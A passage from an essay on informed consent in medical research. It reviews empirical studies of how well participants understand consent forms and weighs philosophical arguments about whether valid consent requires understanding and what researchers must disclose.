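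Adding video seems to help less. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) gave 1,535 people considering a real American study of obesity and heart disease either an 11-page text or the same text with a video presented by a doctor, an actor playing a patient or an animation. The researchers tested 884 people immediately after they agreed to join. Of those who saw only the text, 87.3 percent got at least five of seven questions right, compared with 83.9 to 87.2 percent of those who also got a video, depending on the version.

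The text-only group had little room to improve, and the test did not cover randomization or placebos, the concepts people find hardest. A video might still help with those. But Tam and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which better forms and longer discussions improved understanding and multimedia did not.

The largest improvement came from talking to people. Mantell (2002) reports on research led by Daniel Fitzgerald with people about to enter an HIV programme in Haiti. Only 20 percent passed an oral test after a conventional explanation, but 80 percent passed after a Haitian social worker explained the programme in more depth, using visual props. Mantell does not give the group sizes or say whether the researchers assigned people at random, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller. The extra time, the props or the social worker's knowledge of the community could each have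 caused the improvement.

More discussion does not always improve understanding. *Comparison of group counseling with individual counseling* (Sarkar, Sowmyanarayanan and colleagues, 2010) studied parents in Vellore, India, who were deciding whether to enrol malnourished children in a trial of food supplements. Parents from randomly selected pre-schools discussed the trial with a nurse in groups of four to nine, while the other parents talked to a nurse individually. Two or three days later, interviewers questioned 118 parents and found no significant difference in understanding between those counselled in groups and those counselled individually.

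Almost none of the parents understood the design of the trial. Three in each group knew that chance would decide what their child received, and most of the others thought the pre-school teacher would decide. Only one parent could state the trial's purpose. Fewer than half knew they could leave at any time, and four in five thought refusing could affect their family's medical care. Yet nearly all said they had not felt compelled to join. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 25 percentage points, so group discussion might still have a smaller benefit.

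People with less education and poorer health literacy (the ability to find and use medical information) tend to understand less of what they consent to. *Social Determinants of Health and Informed Consent Comprehension* tested parents of children in cancer trials. Those with limited health literacy averaged 63 points on risks and benefits, compared with 73 for other parents. In a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia, *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* found that only 26 percent of participants in a malnutrition survey understood that it was for research. Emanuel and colleagues report that their improved form did not raise comprehension among less educated and minority participants. A better form can therefore raise average comprehension while doing little for the people who most need help. The Haitian result suggests that explaining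 the study patiently in person might help them more.

### What experts do when people fail

A more demanding approach is to test people before they enrol and explain again whatever they got wrong. Doctors sometimes do this in conversation by asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words, a method called teach-back.

Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt studied a written version of this approach for biobanks, which store blood or tissue samples and health data for future research. In *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"* (2019), they describe asking a panel of experts from several fields to agree on what a person must understand to give valid consent to a biobank. According to an editorial on the work by Sarah Wieten, Jacob Blythe and David Magnus, participants in a national online survey read either a traditional or a simplified consent form and then took a quiz. After each wrong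 answer, they reread the relevant section and answered another question on the same topic. The results showed that many American adults would fail to understand information the panel called essential.

Forgetting is unlikely to explain this result, because participants read the form and took the quiz in the same online survey. Carelessness may partly explain it, since little depended on the quiz. But people who had actually joined a biobank recently also did badly on a different test, averaging six out of eleven true-or-false questions right, which is barely better than guessing.

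Beskow and Weinfurt showed the survey results to the panel. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2019), where Beskow works, the interviews covered whether there should be a threshold for adequate understanding and what should happen to people who do not reach it. Many of the experts were unwilling to exclude those people, even though they had agreed that valid consent required the information. In Medical Xpress' *Study sheds light on importance of comprehension when obtaining biobanking consent* (2019), Beskow concluded that it may be better to treat understanding as an ethical aspiration than as a requirement.

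The experts' reluctance does not show that their original standard was wrong. Giving a sample to a biobank is usually much less dangerous than having an operation, and the experts might have been stricter about a risky drug trial. They may also have thought that something else could justify enrolling someone without valid consent, as in Dougherty's case of the trapped refugee. But a biobank could not easily claim to be acting in the donor's best interests, as the medic could.

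## The argument that requiring understanding excludes competent people

Some philosophers think the biobank experts were right to be reluctant to exclude people, and that the requirement to understand is at fault. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many competent adults do not understand what doctors and researchers disclose to them, even after a fair explanation.
2. If valid consent requires people to understand everything the consent-seeker must disclose, these adults have not given valid consent.
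3. Doctors and researchers must therefore turn them away, or stop the activity altogether if there are too many of them.
4. Both courses do serious harm, so a requirement that leads to them needs a strong justification.
5. Nobody has given one.
6. So valid consent does not require people to understand everything the consent-seeker must disclose.

The test results support the premise about competent adults, and Millum and Bromwich agree that, on the standard view, trial participants who understood poorly did not give valid consent. Researchers could still enroll such people if something other than valid consent justified it. But researchers can seldom appeal to a person's best interests, as Dougherty's medic could, because a trial exposes people to risk mainly for the benefit of others.

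One could also object that the harm a requirement does has no bearing on whether it is a requirement. If a landowner refuses to let a railway cross her land, her refusal may do everyone else great harm, but that does not turn it into permission. The reply is that everyone agrees on what the landowner decided, whereas philosophers disagree on what makes consent valid. One reasonable way to choose between rival conditions is to ask what each would achieve and whom it would hurt.

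### How many people a strict requirement excludes

Suppose a participant must understand ten facts, and 90 percent of people grasp each one. If missing one fact makes a person no more likely to miss another, the share who grasp all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The standard view would exclude the other 65 percent, although more than half of them missed only one fact. With twenty such facts, only 12 percent would qualify. A regulator who requires researchers to disclose more facts would therefore reduce the number of people who can validly consent.

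Someone who reads poorly or is very tired will probably miss several facts. Suppose half the people are strong readers with a 98 percent chance of grasping each fact, and half are weak readers with an 82 percent chance. On average, 90 percent still grasp each fact, but 48 percent now grasp all ten. With the same average, the share who grasp all ten could be as high as 90 percent, if the same tenth of people miss everything, or as low as zero, if everyone misses exactly one fact.

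The results also depend on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Mistakes unrelated | Half strong readers, half weak | Same 10% miss everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 35% | 48% | 90% |
| At least nine | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| At least eight | 93% | 87% | 90% |

Lowering the pass mark to eight lets most people pass, but in the mixed group almost everyone who still fails is a weak reader. A lenient test could therefore exclude few people overall but many of those with little education.

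Defenders of autonomous authorization can say that they have only ever required a grasp of the material facts, not of all ten. This is a better way to relax the requirement than counting correct answers, which would let Helen pass with nine out of ten even though she missed the main risk of her operation. It would also exclude fewer people than requiring all ten facts. If four of the ten are material, and mistakes are unrelated, 66 percent of people would grasp all four.

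But the material facts include the risks, which people often understand badly, so requiring people to understand only the material facts would still exclude some competent people. Bromwich and Rid, in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, cite an interview study in which 63 of 263 research participants said their study carried no risk, and another 37 mentioned only the risks of the standard treatment that came with it.

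Ana Iltis argues that the capacity needed for valid consent should be that of a typical, cognitively normal adult to understand and appreciate information in simple language. Such an adult has only a limited grasp of risk, so a limited grasp should normally be enough. It would be strange to call most adults incompetent to join a trial because of how they reason about probabilities.

Iltis's proposal protects people who cannot understand risk any better than they do. It does less for people like Helen, who could have understood the warning but didn't, because it sets a standard for the capacity to understand, not for what someone understood on a particular occasion. "Typical" also has to be read generously, because if it meant average, about half of adults would fail the standard. Iltis adds that investigators should sometimes require a better than typical capacity to understand risk, so she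 accepts that some studies should exclude some normal adults.

### Trials that would have to stop

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, gives an influential version of the exclusion argument, which he first published in *The Lancet* in 2003. He argues that the standard view wrongly treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard, makes investigators wholly responsible for what participants understand, and requires researchers to end many otherwise ethical trials.

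In *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, Bromwich (2014) rejects Sreenivasan's conclusion but finds his point about aspirations instructive. Sreenivasan argues that informed consent consists of two separate duties, to disclose information and to obtain voluntary consent. He says that researchers disclose information in the hope that people will understand it, and that the standard view turns this hope into a condition of valid consent. The distinction between a hope and a condition is useful, but it does not show that understanding is only a hope. A driving instructor hopes that her pupils will learn to brake, and they must also be able to brake to pass the test. Sreenivasan still needs a reason to think that understanding is not likewise required for valid consent.

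The charge about responsibility describes what many researchers believe. For example, *Evaluation of two communication tools, slideshow and theater, to improve participants’ understanding*, a study from Pemba Island in Tanzania, states that investigators are responsible for ensuring an appropriate level of understanding before anyone takes part. That seems too much to ask when a capable adult ignores a clear explanation. But who is responsible for a failure to understand is a separate question from whether the failure invalidates consent. One could hold participants partly responsible for their own ignorance and still say that their consent is invalid.

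The harm to research is therefore the most important part of his case. In a 2005 paper that Bromwich quotes, Sreenivasan warns that enforcing comprehension would "imperil clinical research of considerable moral value and importance", and says the justification for it would have to be "pretty impressive". He considers the suggestion that people need to understand a trial's risks and benefits to protect their interests, and replies that their interests are sometimes safe anyway. This is so in trials that have passed ethical review, comply with the regulations, are past Phase I (the earliest safety testing in people), and are favourable to the participant even without counting the benefits to future patients. A participant with the therapeutic misconception in such a trial is wrong about the risks and benefits, but the mistake does not harm her interests.

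Bromwich argues that no trial fits this description. Researchers almost always need extra blood samples, scans or biopsies to collect their data, and these carry risk without helping the patient. This is true even of a trial that looks no riskier than ordinary care because it randomly assigns patients to one of two established treatments when doctors disagree about which is better. The extra procedures make such a trial slightly worse for the patient than ordinary care, and if she doesn't know this, she cannot protect herself. The remaining studies, such as those that only track how patients do under normal treatment, need no extra procedures. Bromwich thinks their participants do not have the therapeutic misconception, because they are right to believe that their care is directed at their own wellbeing.

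She also rules out the obvious repair of extending Sreenivasan's argument to all low-risk research. He can excuse participants' ignorance only because their clinical interests are already safe, so he can't excuse it in a study that is even slightly riskier than ordinary care.

Bromwich's reply greatly reduces the number of trials Sreenivasan can defend, but probably not to zero. For example, researchers could randomly assign patients to two standard drugs and learn the results from routine medical records. A patient who thought her doctor had picked the better drug for her would have a therapeutic misconception in the usual sense, but taking part would not disadvantage her or expose her to extra risk. Bromwich's comparison with ordinary care also matters less for patients who cannot get that care, since a trial with a few additional blood tests may be much better for them than the alternative.

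Bromwich agrees with Sreenivasan that participants need not understand everything researchers must tell them, and denies only that Sreenivasan has shown they can give valid consent while ignorant of the risks.

### Turning away people who want to take part

While Sreenivasan emphasizes the loss to research, Miller and Wertheimer are also concerned with the people directly involved. They make four objections to autonomous authorization as a test of valid consent:

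- It does not take proper account of how the risks and benefits of taking part should affect the standard for valid consent.
- It prevents people from consenting with less than substantial understanding, even when taking part would probably suit their preferences and either benefit them or be unlikely to harm them.
- It denies investigators fair notice of when they may treat someone's consent as valid.
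- It threatens the reasonable limits on what investigators must do to make sure that people understand.

Miller and Wertheimer illustrate the objections with two imaginary depression trials, described in *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance* by PRIM&R, an American research ethics organization. In one trial, researchers randomly assign patients to two standard treatments with similar expected risks and benefits. The researchers explain this clearly, but some patients still believe that a doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think rejecting these patients' consent would be disrespectful, because the patients chose to take part after an adequate explanation and the trial is favourable to them.

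The other trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. Here, Miller and Wertheimer think the same mistake does invalidate consent, because a patient who expects her doctor to choose her treatment doesn't realize she might get no active treatment. In their view, how much a person must understand depends on what she stands to lose.

PRIM&R objects that people should know they are research subjects however small the risk. Research follows a fixed plan to produce general knowledge, and respect for participants means caring whether they realize this. The objection has some force in the trial of two standard treatments. The patient who expects a doctor to choose her treatment has chosen something the trial does not offer, so enrolling her hardly respects her choice. But if she would be just as happy with random assignment, it seems excessive to say that the researchers have wronged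 her.

A researcher who discovers a participant's mistake can also explain again before deciding whether to turn her away. In the Haitian study, far more people passed after a fuller explanation, which suggests that explaining again could greatly reduce the number excluded. Mantell quotes the study's leader, Daniel Fitzgerald, as concluding that participants in a less developed country can understand a complex consent form if researchers take enough care.

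This is a good reply to the argument that the failures of ordinary consent forms show understanding is out of reach. But one in five people still failed after the better explanation, and some people don't want a longer one. None of the participants in *Participants’ perceptions and understanding of a malaria clinical trial in Bangladesh* felt like asking questions about the research procedures. One said, "I do not need to understand well", because he was cured and happy, though he might have been more curious if the treatment had failed.

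Excluding people can also protect them. Bromwich and Rid point out that the riskier something is, the less willing people usually are to do it, especially if it offers them no direct benefit. People who understand the risks of a high-risk study are therefore more likely to decline, so those who agree to join are more likely to have misunderstood the risks than those who join a low-risk study. Excluding people who misunderstood a dangerous study will often keep them out of a study they would have refused had they understood it, but the trial of two standard treatments poses little risk for exclusion to protect them from.

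Some medical practice already accepts this kind of exclusion. Taylor notes that it is generally accepted that people should be allowed to donate a kidney or plasma only after showing that they understand the medical risks. Doctors have an understandable reason to be strict, since donation does nothing for the donor's own health. The requirement may exist because a donor's uninformed consent is invalid, or because doctors should not perform certain procedures on people who misunderstand them, even with valid consent.

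Bromwich and Rid give a more practical answer to the complaints about fair notice and the burden on investigators. They defend autonomous authorization but deny that it requires quizzing every participant. Suppose a study involves three blood draws and collects anonymous medical information. The investigator explains its purpose and risks in simple language, and an adult with no sign of cognitive impairment agrees to take part. Bromwich and Rid say the investigator may presume that he has understood, just as she may presume that he is competent. Riskier or more complicated studies require more checking.

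Bromwich and Rid's rule tells investigators what they may do and saves them a lot of work, but it doesn't make anyone's consent valid. If the man agreed without listening, which Bromwich and Rid call "lazy consent", the investigator is blameless but the man's consent is invalid. The rule solves much of the practical problem of exclusion because it lets some people whose consent is invalid take part unnoticed. Miller and Wertheimer would say that the investigator has the man's permission, while Bromwich and Rid would say only that the investigator reasonably believes he has given it.

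According to PRIM&R, Miller and Wertheimer also observe that most people who accept autonomous authorization do not conclude that the therapeutic misconception invalidates consent, or that a considerable share of current research is unethical. Miller and Wertheimer take this inconsistency as evidence against the theory. It is some evidence, since people often recognize a bad principle by its results before they can say what is wrong with it. But researchers and ethics committees also have an interest in keeping trials going, so they may tolerate misunderstanding partly for convenience.

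### Consenting and refusing in ignorance

Bromwich quotes Sreenivasan's more radical claim that, if reliable, independent reviewers judge a trial to be good for its participants, an ignorant decision to join should count for as much as an ignorant decision not to join. Nobody thinks a researcher may enrol a person against his will because his refusal rests on a misunderstanding. Sreenivasan is in effect asking why ignorance should invalidate consent but not refusal.

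Bromwich answers that people start with a right to control their own bodies, and others have a duty not to interfere with them. That duty remains when someone refuses a procedure out of ignorance, so leaving him alone doesn't wrong him, though he may lose a benefit. Consent normally removes that duty, but if ignorance prevents it from doing so, anyone who goes ahead with the procedure violates his rights.

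This explains why an ignorant refusal binds the doctor without any test of understanding, but it does not show how much understanding consent requires. Helen's surgeon wrongs her only if her failure to understand the risk to her voice was enough to invalidate her consent, which is the point in dispute. Bromwich's answer works best when a patient has no idea what she is permitting, because it is then unclear which duty she has released the doctor from. Bromwich herself concludes only that participants "must have some understanding of what they are permitting", and notes that one can sell a laptop without understanding what the buyer plans to do with it.

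Sreenivasan's comparison therefore fails as a general rule, but the people he wants to include may still be able to consent. They could know that they were joining a study and taking a particular drug, and be ignorant only of how its risks compare with those of ordinary care.

### What laypeople count as valid consent

Both sides appeal to intuitions about particular cases, and some experiments have tested how widely people share them. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers asked American adults about people who agree to something because of a lie. In one story, Marvin is considering an elective ankle operation, which he would refuse if he had to pay for it. His doctor falsely says that his insurance will cover it, and Marvin agrees. Ninety-seven people rated how far he had consented on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 66.6, and 35 percent gave the maximum. In another story, an investigator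 lies about the purpose of a study, and 51 people rated the participant's consent at 72.6 on average. Most people in a nationally representative sample also saw these cases as consensual.

They might have meant only that Marvin had said yes, not that his "yes" gave the doctor permission. Sommers therefore gave 101 people one of two versions of a story about Sophia, who is about to have ankle surgery. Her surgeon offers to fix a bunion at the same time. In one version he lies about her insurance and she agrees. In the other he tells the truth and she refuses, but he fixes the bunion anyway. Those who read about the lie rated her consent at 42.1 on average, while those who read about the refusal rated it at 7.7. Those who read about the lie also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating, giving an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 in the other group.

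People gave Sophia's deceived "yes" some moral weight, but her average rating was below the middle of the scale. Of those who read about the lie, 60 percent said that as jurors they would find that the surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69 percent of those who read that she refused. The difference was not significant.

If people think that someone can consent after being deliberately lied to, they would probably say the same about someone who honestly failed to understand. That favours Sreenivasan's view, and Miller and Wertheimer's. But the surgeons lied about money, and people may care more about missing a medical risk. Sommers found that people's judgments resemble an old legal distinction between lies about the nature of an act, which undermine consent, and lies about tangential matters, which do not. This distinction resembles the one between understanding an act and understanding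 its risks and alternatives, although a grave risk might not seem tangential to anyone. A follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023), reports that a linguistic test of how people think about actions, based on the word "by", also predicts whether they see consent. Sommers also warns that a survey of people's views does not settle what is morally right.

In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) tested whether people care that someone has decided well or only that he was able to. They randomly assigned participants to read about a person who weighed the pros and cons, one who could have but did not, or one who could not. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the person's "yes" counted as consent.

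| What the person agreed to | Participants analysed | Able, and decided well | Able, but decided badly | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search | 364 | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with a specific reason for deciding badly | 384 | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| The sale of her bracelet | 153 | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In both surgery experiments, participants rated the careless person's consent about as highly as the careful person's, or slightly higher. This was true even when the story said that surgery was the wrong choice for him and that he would have refused if he had thought about it. Being unable to decide well lowered the ratings much more than carelessness did, but they were still above the middle of the scale in both experiments. Since nearly everyone in the philosophical debate thinks capacity is necessary, some participants may have been using "consent" more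 loosely than philosophers do.

In the version of the second experiment closest to the dispute about understanding, Marvin could have obtained crucial information before agreeing to surgery but did not. Ratings of his consent appeared closer to those for the man who was unable to inform himself than to those for the man who did, though neither difference was statistically significant. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that people may have medical norms of informed consent in mind, or that the pattern may be chance. It is hard to tell, because an average of only about 32 people read each version. Marvin also differs from Helen, who heard a full explanation but failed to take in part of it.

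In the bracelet experiment, Jessica is recovering in hospital when Sam asks if he may sell her precious diamond bracelet. He cares only about the money and suspects she will regret agreeing. An innocent stranger, Melanie, then buys it online. When Jessica had thought carefully, 81 percent of participants said Melanie was now the rightful owner. The figure was 57 percent when Jessica could have thought carefully but had not, and 21 percent when medication had left her unable to. Carelessness therefore did make a difference here, perhaps because some participants doubted that someone recovering in hospital could think clearly.

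Participants also separated the validity of Jessica's consent from whether Sam had acted well. When she was able to think but agreed carelessly, they rated her consent 4.80 on average, but rated the moral acceptability of Sam's selling the bracelet only 2.43. Millum and Bromwich similarly judge that Billy, the inattentive patient, could validly consent to a brain implant even though it might be wrong to enrol him. The ratings suggest that people who object to enrolling someone who has not understood may be objecting to how the researcher treats her, without thinking her consent is invalid.

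## What the person seeking consent must disclose

How a researcher treats people can also affect whether their consent is valid, even when it doesn't change what they understand. Millum and Bromwich argue for this with two cases about an experimental drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D.

In one case, the researcher knows only about A and B, because nobody has discovered C or D yet. She tells the participant about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the other case, the researcher also knows about C but tells the participant the same things. Each participant understands everything the researcher says and agrees to take the drug.

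It seems clear to Millum and Bromwich that the consent is valid if nobody knew about C, and invalid if the researcher hid it. The cases come from their earlier paper, *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2013), where they rule out some simpler explanations. Both participants are competent, and nobody threatened them. They understand the same facts, and neither has heard about D. The only difference is that one researcher withheld something she knew.

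### What the two cases show

On the standard view, a participant must understand whatever the researcher must disclose, because he needs that information to protect his interests or to decide according to his values. But a risk that nobody has discovered threatens his health as much as one the researcher hides, and knowing about it might deter him just as much. If valid consent requires him to understand the risk, his consent is invalid in both cases. Hardly anyone could then consent to a trial, since researchers run trials to find out things that nobody knows. If valid consent doesn't require him to understand the risk, the standard view cannot explain what goes wrong when the researcher hides it.

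A defender could say that the participant must understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. This gives the right answer in both cases, but Millum and Bromwich object that it abandons the reason for requiring understanding. Understanding exactly what one researcher happens to know does not seem enough for a participant to protect himself. Whether he knows what he is agreeing to depends on his own mind and on the thing he is agreeing to, and does not seem to depend on what the researcher knows.

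Another repair would require the participant to understand every relevant fact that he could have learned. He could have learned about C from the researcher who hid it, but not from anyone while it was undiscovered. Millum and Bromwich reply by changing the case in which the researcher is unaware of C, so that an acquaintance of the participant has just read an unpublished study that reports it. The participant could now have learned about C, so the repair implies that his consent is invalid. That is implausible, and so is the idea that the researcher should have told him something she had no way of knowing.

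These cases leave Helen's position open. Suppose a third researcher honestly discloses A, B and C, but the participant understands only A and B, the same facts the other two participants understood. The original cases show that ignorance of C does not by itself invalidate consent, but that hiding C does. Someone could accept both points and still require participants to understand whatever an honest researcher tells them.

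Millum and Bromwich would ask why the researcher's knowledge should affect what the participant must understand. One possible answer is that people could not consent to research at all if they had to understand undiscovered risks, whereas many can understand the risks that researchers disclose. Requiring them to understand the disclosed risks would then be a compromise between protecting people and leaving them able to consent. Whether it is a good compromise depends partly on how many people it would exclude.

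### Withholding information as control

Bromwich and Millum argue that researchers must disclose risks mainly to avoid taking control of a decision that belongs to the participant. A thief controls his victim's decision to hand over a wallet by threatening to stab him. In their view, a researcher who hides a risk also controls the participant's decision, because she determines what he gets to consider. His consent is then not voluntary enough to be valid. They conclude that what a participant must understand is a separate question.

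Bromwich and Millum call it "fraudulent disclosure" when a researcher withholds information that might lead someone to refuse, even if the researcher means well. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly a weakened body would reject them. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity and said it would cause a lump that would disappear within a few weeks. He did not mention cancer or say that the procedure was experimental. The researchers thought it made no medical difference that the cells were cancerous, and that the word would frighten people needlessly. Bromwich and Millum argue that this worry was evidence that patients might refuse if they knew, so the researchers had to tell them the cells were cancerous.

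In their 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich turn the idea into a rule. The person asking for consent must disclose a piece of information if and only if:

- she knows it;
- she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision; and
- she judges that he would reasonably expect her to tell him.

If the person seeking consent is unsure what is relevant to the person she is asking, she should start with what would probably matter to someone in his position and then ask whether he wants to know more.

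The condition about expectations helps to explain how a doctor can deceive a patient by leaving something out. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower spine, get a headache from it. Patients expect doctors to mention common and unpleasant side effects, so if a doctor lists other risks but not the headache, most patients will infer that there is no risk of one.

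The condition about reasonable expectations also applies to private matters. Bromwich and Millum imagine a participant who has vowed never to support the projects of adulterers, and who asks the researcher whether she has ever been unfaithful. Her answer would affect his decision. Bromwich and Millum's 2013 definition of fraudulent disclosure did not mention expectations, so they had to say that her right to privacy outweighed her duty to disclose. With the added condition, they can say that he could not reasonably expect an answer. She should still tell him that she won't answer, so that he can decide whether to join without knowing.

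But "reasonably expect" is ambiguous. It could mean what people can predict doctors will say. In that case, patients under the Hippocratic ethos, who expected doctors to conceal most things, had no claim to hear about risks, and a secretive profession could reduce its duties by lowering expectations. It could instead mean what people are entitled to hear, but then the rule depends on a further account of that entitlement, which does not obviously follow from the idea of control.

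The condition about relevance also needs interpreting. Chwang argues in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice* that consent can be valid even if the person isn't told facts that could not affect their decision. A doctor treating mild dehydration may use whichever of two equally good intravenous fluids is closer, without telling the patient about the other. But a researcher comparing the same two fluids must by law tell participants that their fluid will be chosen at random. Chwang thinks that, with some qualifications, the researcher should be allowed to disclose as little as the doctor.

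Chwang separates what doctors must disclose for consent to be valid from what they should tell patients for other reasons. Someone who must lose a leg to survive will want to know whether the amputation will hurt, and it would be grossly inappropriate not to tell him, even if the answer would not change his mind. This distinction is sound, but Chwang's conclusion about research is harder to apply. Some people may object to having chance decide their treatment even when the options are equally good, and a researcher cannot easily identify them without mentioning randomization.

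### A duty to put people in a good position to choose

Dougherty thinks researchers must disclose information because they have a duty to help people decide. He adapts an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut through the site and is hurt. Whether the pedestrian's choice to walk there excuses the officials depends on what he was thinking and on whether they took reasonable steps to contain the danger and warn people about it.

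Dougherty draws a general principle from this. If one person has a duty to help another make a decision, and her failure to do so explains why he decides as he does, she cannot use his decision to justify interfering with his body or property.

In Dougherty's main medical example, a physician does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form and has the operation. The physician cannot appeal to the patient's consent, because it resulted from the physician's failure to tell him about the sterility. If sterility had made no difference to the patient's decision, the physician would still have been negligent, but this principle would not make the consent invalid.

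On Dougherty's view, people only have a duty to do what others can reasonably expect of them. Suppose a researcher in 1900 gives a patient a radium enema and discloses every danger the researcher knows of. Nobody has yet discovered that radioactivity is harmful, so the researcher has no duty to warn the patient about it. Now suppose a researcher gives the same enema in 2000, knows the danger, and says nothing. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher's silence invalidated his consent. Millum and Bromwich reach the same verdicts about the drug with four risks, but Dougherty doesn't use the idea of control to reach them.

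The two accounts disagree about lazy failures to disclose. Dougherty describes a researcher who does not hand out information sheets because she believes that nobody reads them. She knows the facts and chooses not to provide them, so she meets Bromwich and Millum's definition of fraudulent disclosure. Dougherty agrees that she failed in a duty but denies that she is controlling anyone. He compares her to a professor who lazily writes a misleading course description. The professor improperly influenced the students' choices, but it would be strange to call this control or fraud.

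This is a good objection. Taylor makes a similar point about the doctor who leaves a side effect off her list because she can't be bothered. If anyone who knowingly leaves a gap in another person's knowledge is controlling him, "control" covers conduct that has little in common with the thief's.

Bromwich and Millum also disagree with Dougherty about negligence. Suppose several leading journals have reported risk C, but the researcher has not read them. Bromwich and Millum say that she cannot control a decision with information she does not have. The participant's consent may therefore be valid, even though the researcher has broken a separate professional duty to keep up with her field. They treat her differently if she deliberately avoided finding out, because she then does exercise illegitimate control. Dougherty's duty to disclose covers whatever a researcher can reasonably be expected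 to know, so his principle implies that the consent is invalid if the participant would have refused on learning of the risk.

Dougherty's account seems better here. When the researcher says there may be unknown risks, the participant will take her to mean risks unknown to medicine, not ones she would have found by reading the journals. He relies on her to have done that reading and usually could not do it himself.

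The table supposes that the participant would have refused if he had understood risk C.

| What the researcher does about risk C | Bromwich and Millum | Dougherty's duty to help |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot know about it | Consent can be valid | No breach |
| Hides it to avoid worrying people | Invalid, because of control | Invalid, because of the breach |
| Knows about it but is too lazy to mention it | Invalid, because of control | Invalid, but she controls nobody |
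| Should know about it but has not kept up | Can be valid; she breaks a separate duty | Invalid, because of the breach |
| Explains it clearly, but he does not listen | Can be valid | No breach |

On Dougherty's account, consent can be valid even when someone breaches a duty to disclose. He imagines a politician who illegally conceals a campaign donation and goes to dinner with a neighbour who would never have invited him had he known about the donation. The politician is not trespassing, because his duty to disclose donations exists for the sake of the public, not to help the neighbour choose his guests. Researchers likewise disclose who funds them partly so that others can hold them to account. If they fail to disclose this, consent is invalid only if they also owed the information to the participant to help him decide. They might owe it to Daniel, for example, who would never have knowingly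 joined a trial funded by a tobacco company.

### The fair transaction model

Miller and Wertheimer base their whole account of consent on how the person seeking it behaves. Under their fair transaction model, a researcher may proceed if she has treated the person fairly and responds reasonably to his apparent agreement. As PRIM&R explains, the model does not require comprehension for valid consent. Millum and Bromwich, by contrast, add a minimal requirement of understanding to their disclosure rule.

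The model is attractive to anyone who has to act on another person's "yes". Helen's surgeon can control the quality of the explanation and look for signs of confusion, but cannot directly observe what Helen understands. If her permission depends on her understanding, the surgeon could do everything right, still operate without permission, and never find out.

It is less clear how the model fits Miller and Wertheimer's own judgement that the therapeutic misconception invalidates consent to the placebo trial, because that judgement seems to require understanding. One way to reconcile the two is to say that researchers must do more to treat people fairly when the stakes are higher. A researcher who knows how common this mistake is, and what harm it could cause, treats people unfairly if she does not check for it. But if she checks carefully and a participant still hides his mistake, the model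 seems to imply that she may enrol him.

The model also needs something like Millum and Bromwich's rule or Dougherty's duty to specify what "fair" requires, because a researcher can't tell from the word alone which side effects to mention.

Even someone who accepts the model may hesitate to call Helen's consent informed. They could say that she gave the surgeon permission without being informed, or they could count people as informed if they either know the facts or had a fair chance to learn them. The choice of words matters little, because the surgeon wronged her only if her permission was missing.

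A more substantial compromise would require only a fair opportunity to understand for routine procedures, but actual understanding for dangerous ones. This matches many people's reactions, but its defenders would have to explain why danger changes what valid consent requires, and not just how hard a doctor must work to explain the procedure.

### What counts as an opportunity to understand

These accounts would all be too permissive if reciting the facts in any way counted as giving the person an opportunity to understand them. Bromwich and Millum say the consent-seeker must be willing and able to explain the information in a way she reasonably thinks the person could understand, and must let him know that she is willing. She should speak clearly, use a language he speaks, write the form at a reading level he can manage, and invite questions. They also quote the Belmont Report, an American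 statement of research ethics, which warns against rushed or disorganized explanations and against leaving people too little time to think.

In one of Bromwich and Millum's cases, Tiffani has Parkinson's disease and wants to help other patients without making her own symptoms worse. A researcher explains a study to her in English, her native language. He says that the drug may cause "blockade of transmission of certain electrical impulses in the heart", a phrase from a real American consent form, and she cannot tell whether the study is safe for her. Bromwich and Millum think most people would agree that her consent would be invalid if she signed at that point.

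Many consent forms are hard to read. Bromwich and Millum cite a 2003 study of the standard wording that American medical schools provided for consent forms. On average, the wording required slightly more than a tenth-grade reading level, while about half of American adults read at an eighth-grade level or below. Handing such a form to many of those adults would not give them an opportunity to understand it.

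What a researcher must explain also depends on where she works. In most places she can treat a blood sample as a minor matter, but Millum and Bromwich point out that where people believe others use blood for sorcery, she may have to explain exactly what will happen to the sample.

A researcher must also take account of common misunderstandings. Bromwich and Millum describe Dr Singh, who learns at a conference how widespread the therapeutic misconception is but keeps enrolling patients as before. In their view, she has not properly fulfilled her duty to disclose, because she now knows that her usual explanation is likely to leave patients with a false belief. This is a demanding standard. Emanuel and colleagues' redesigned form more than doubled the share of readers who could name a drug's most common risk. A researcher who knows of such results and keeps using a form like the original, though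 she could easily improve it, is in much the same position as Dr Singh.

The duty to explain can grow during a conversation. Dougherty says that for some low-risk studies, a researcher need only give people an information sheet. If a participant then says that he has not understood it, she may have to talk it through with him. What counts as a reasonable step depends on her evidence about what he has understood, so the sheet may still have been adequate at first. She also does not have to go on explaining forever. Helen asked no questions, so her surgeon had no reason to try again. If Helen had looked puzzled when the surgeon mentioned her vocal cords, the surgeon should have explained further.

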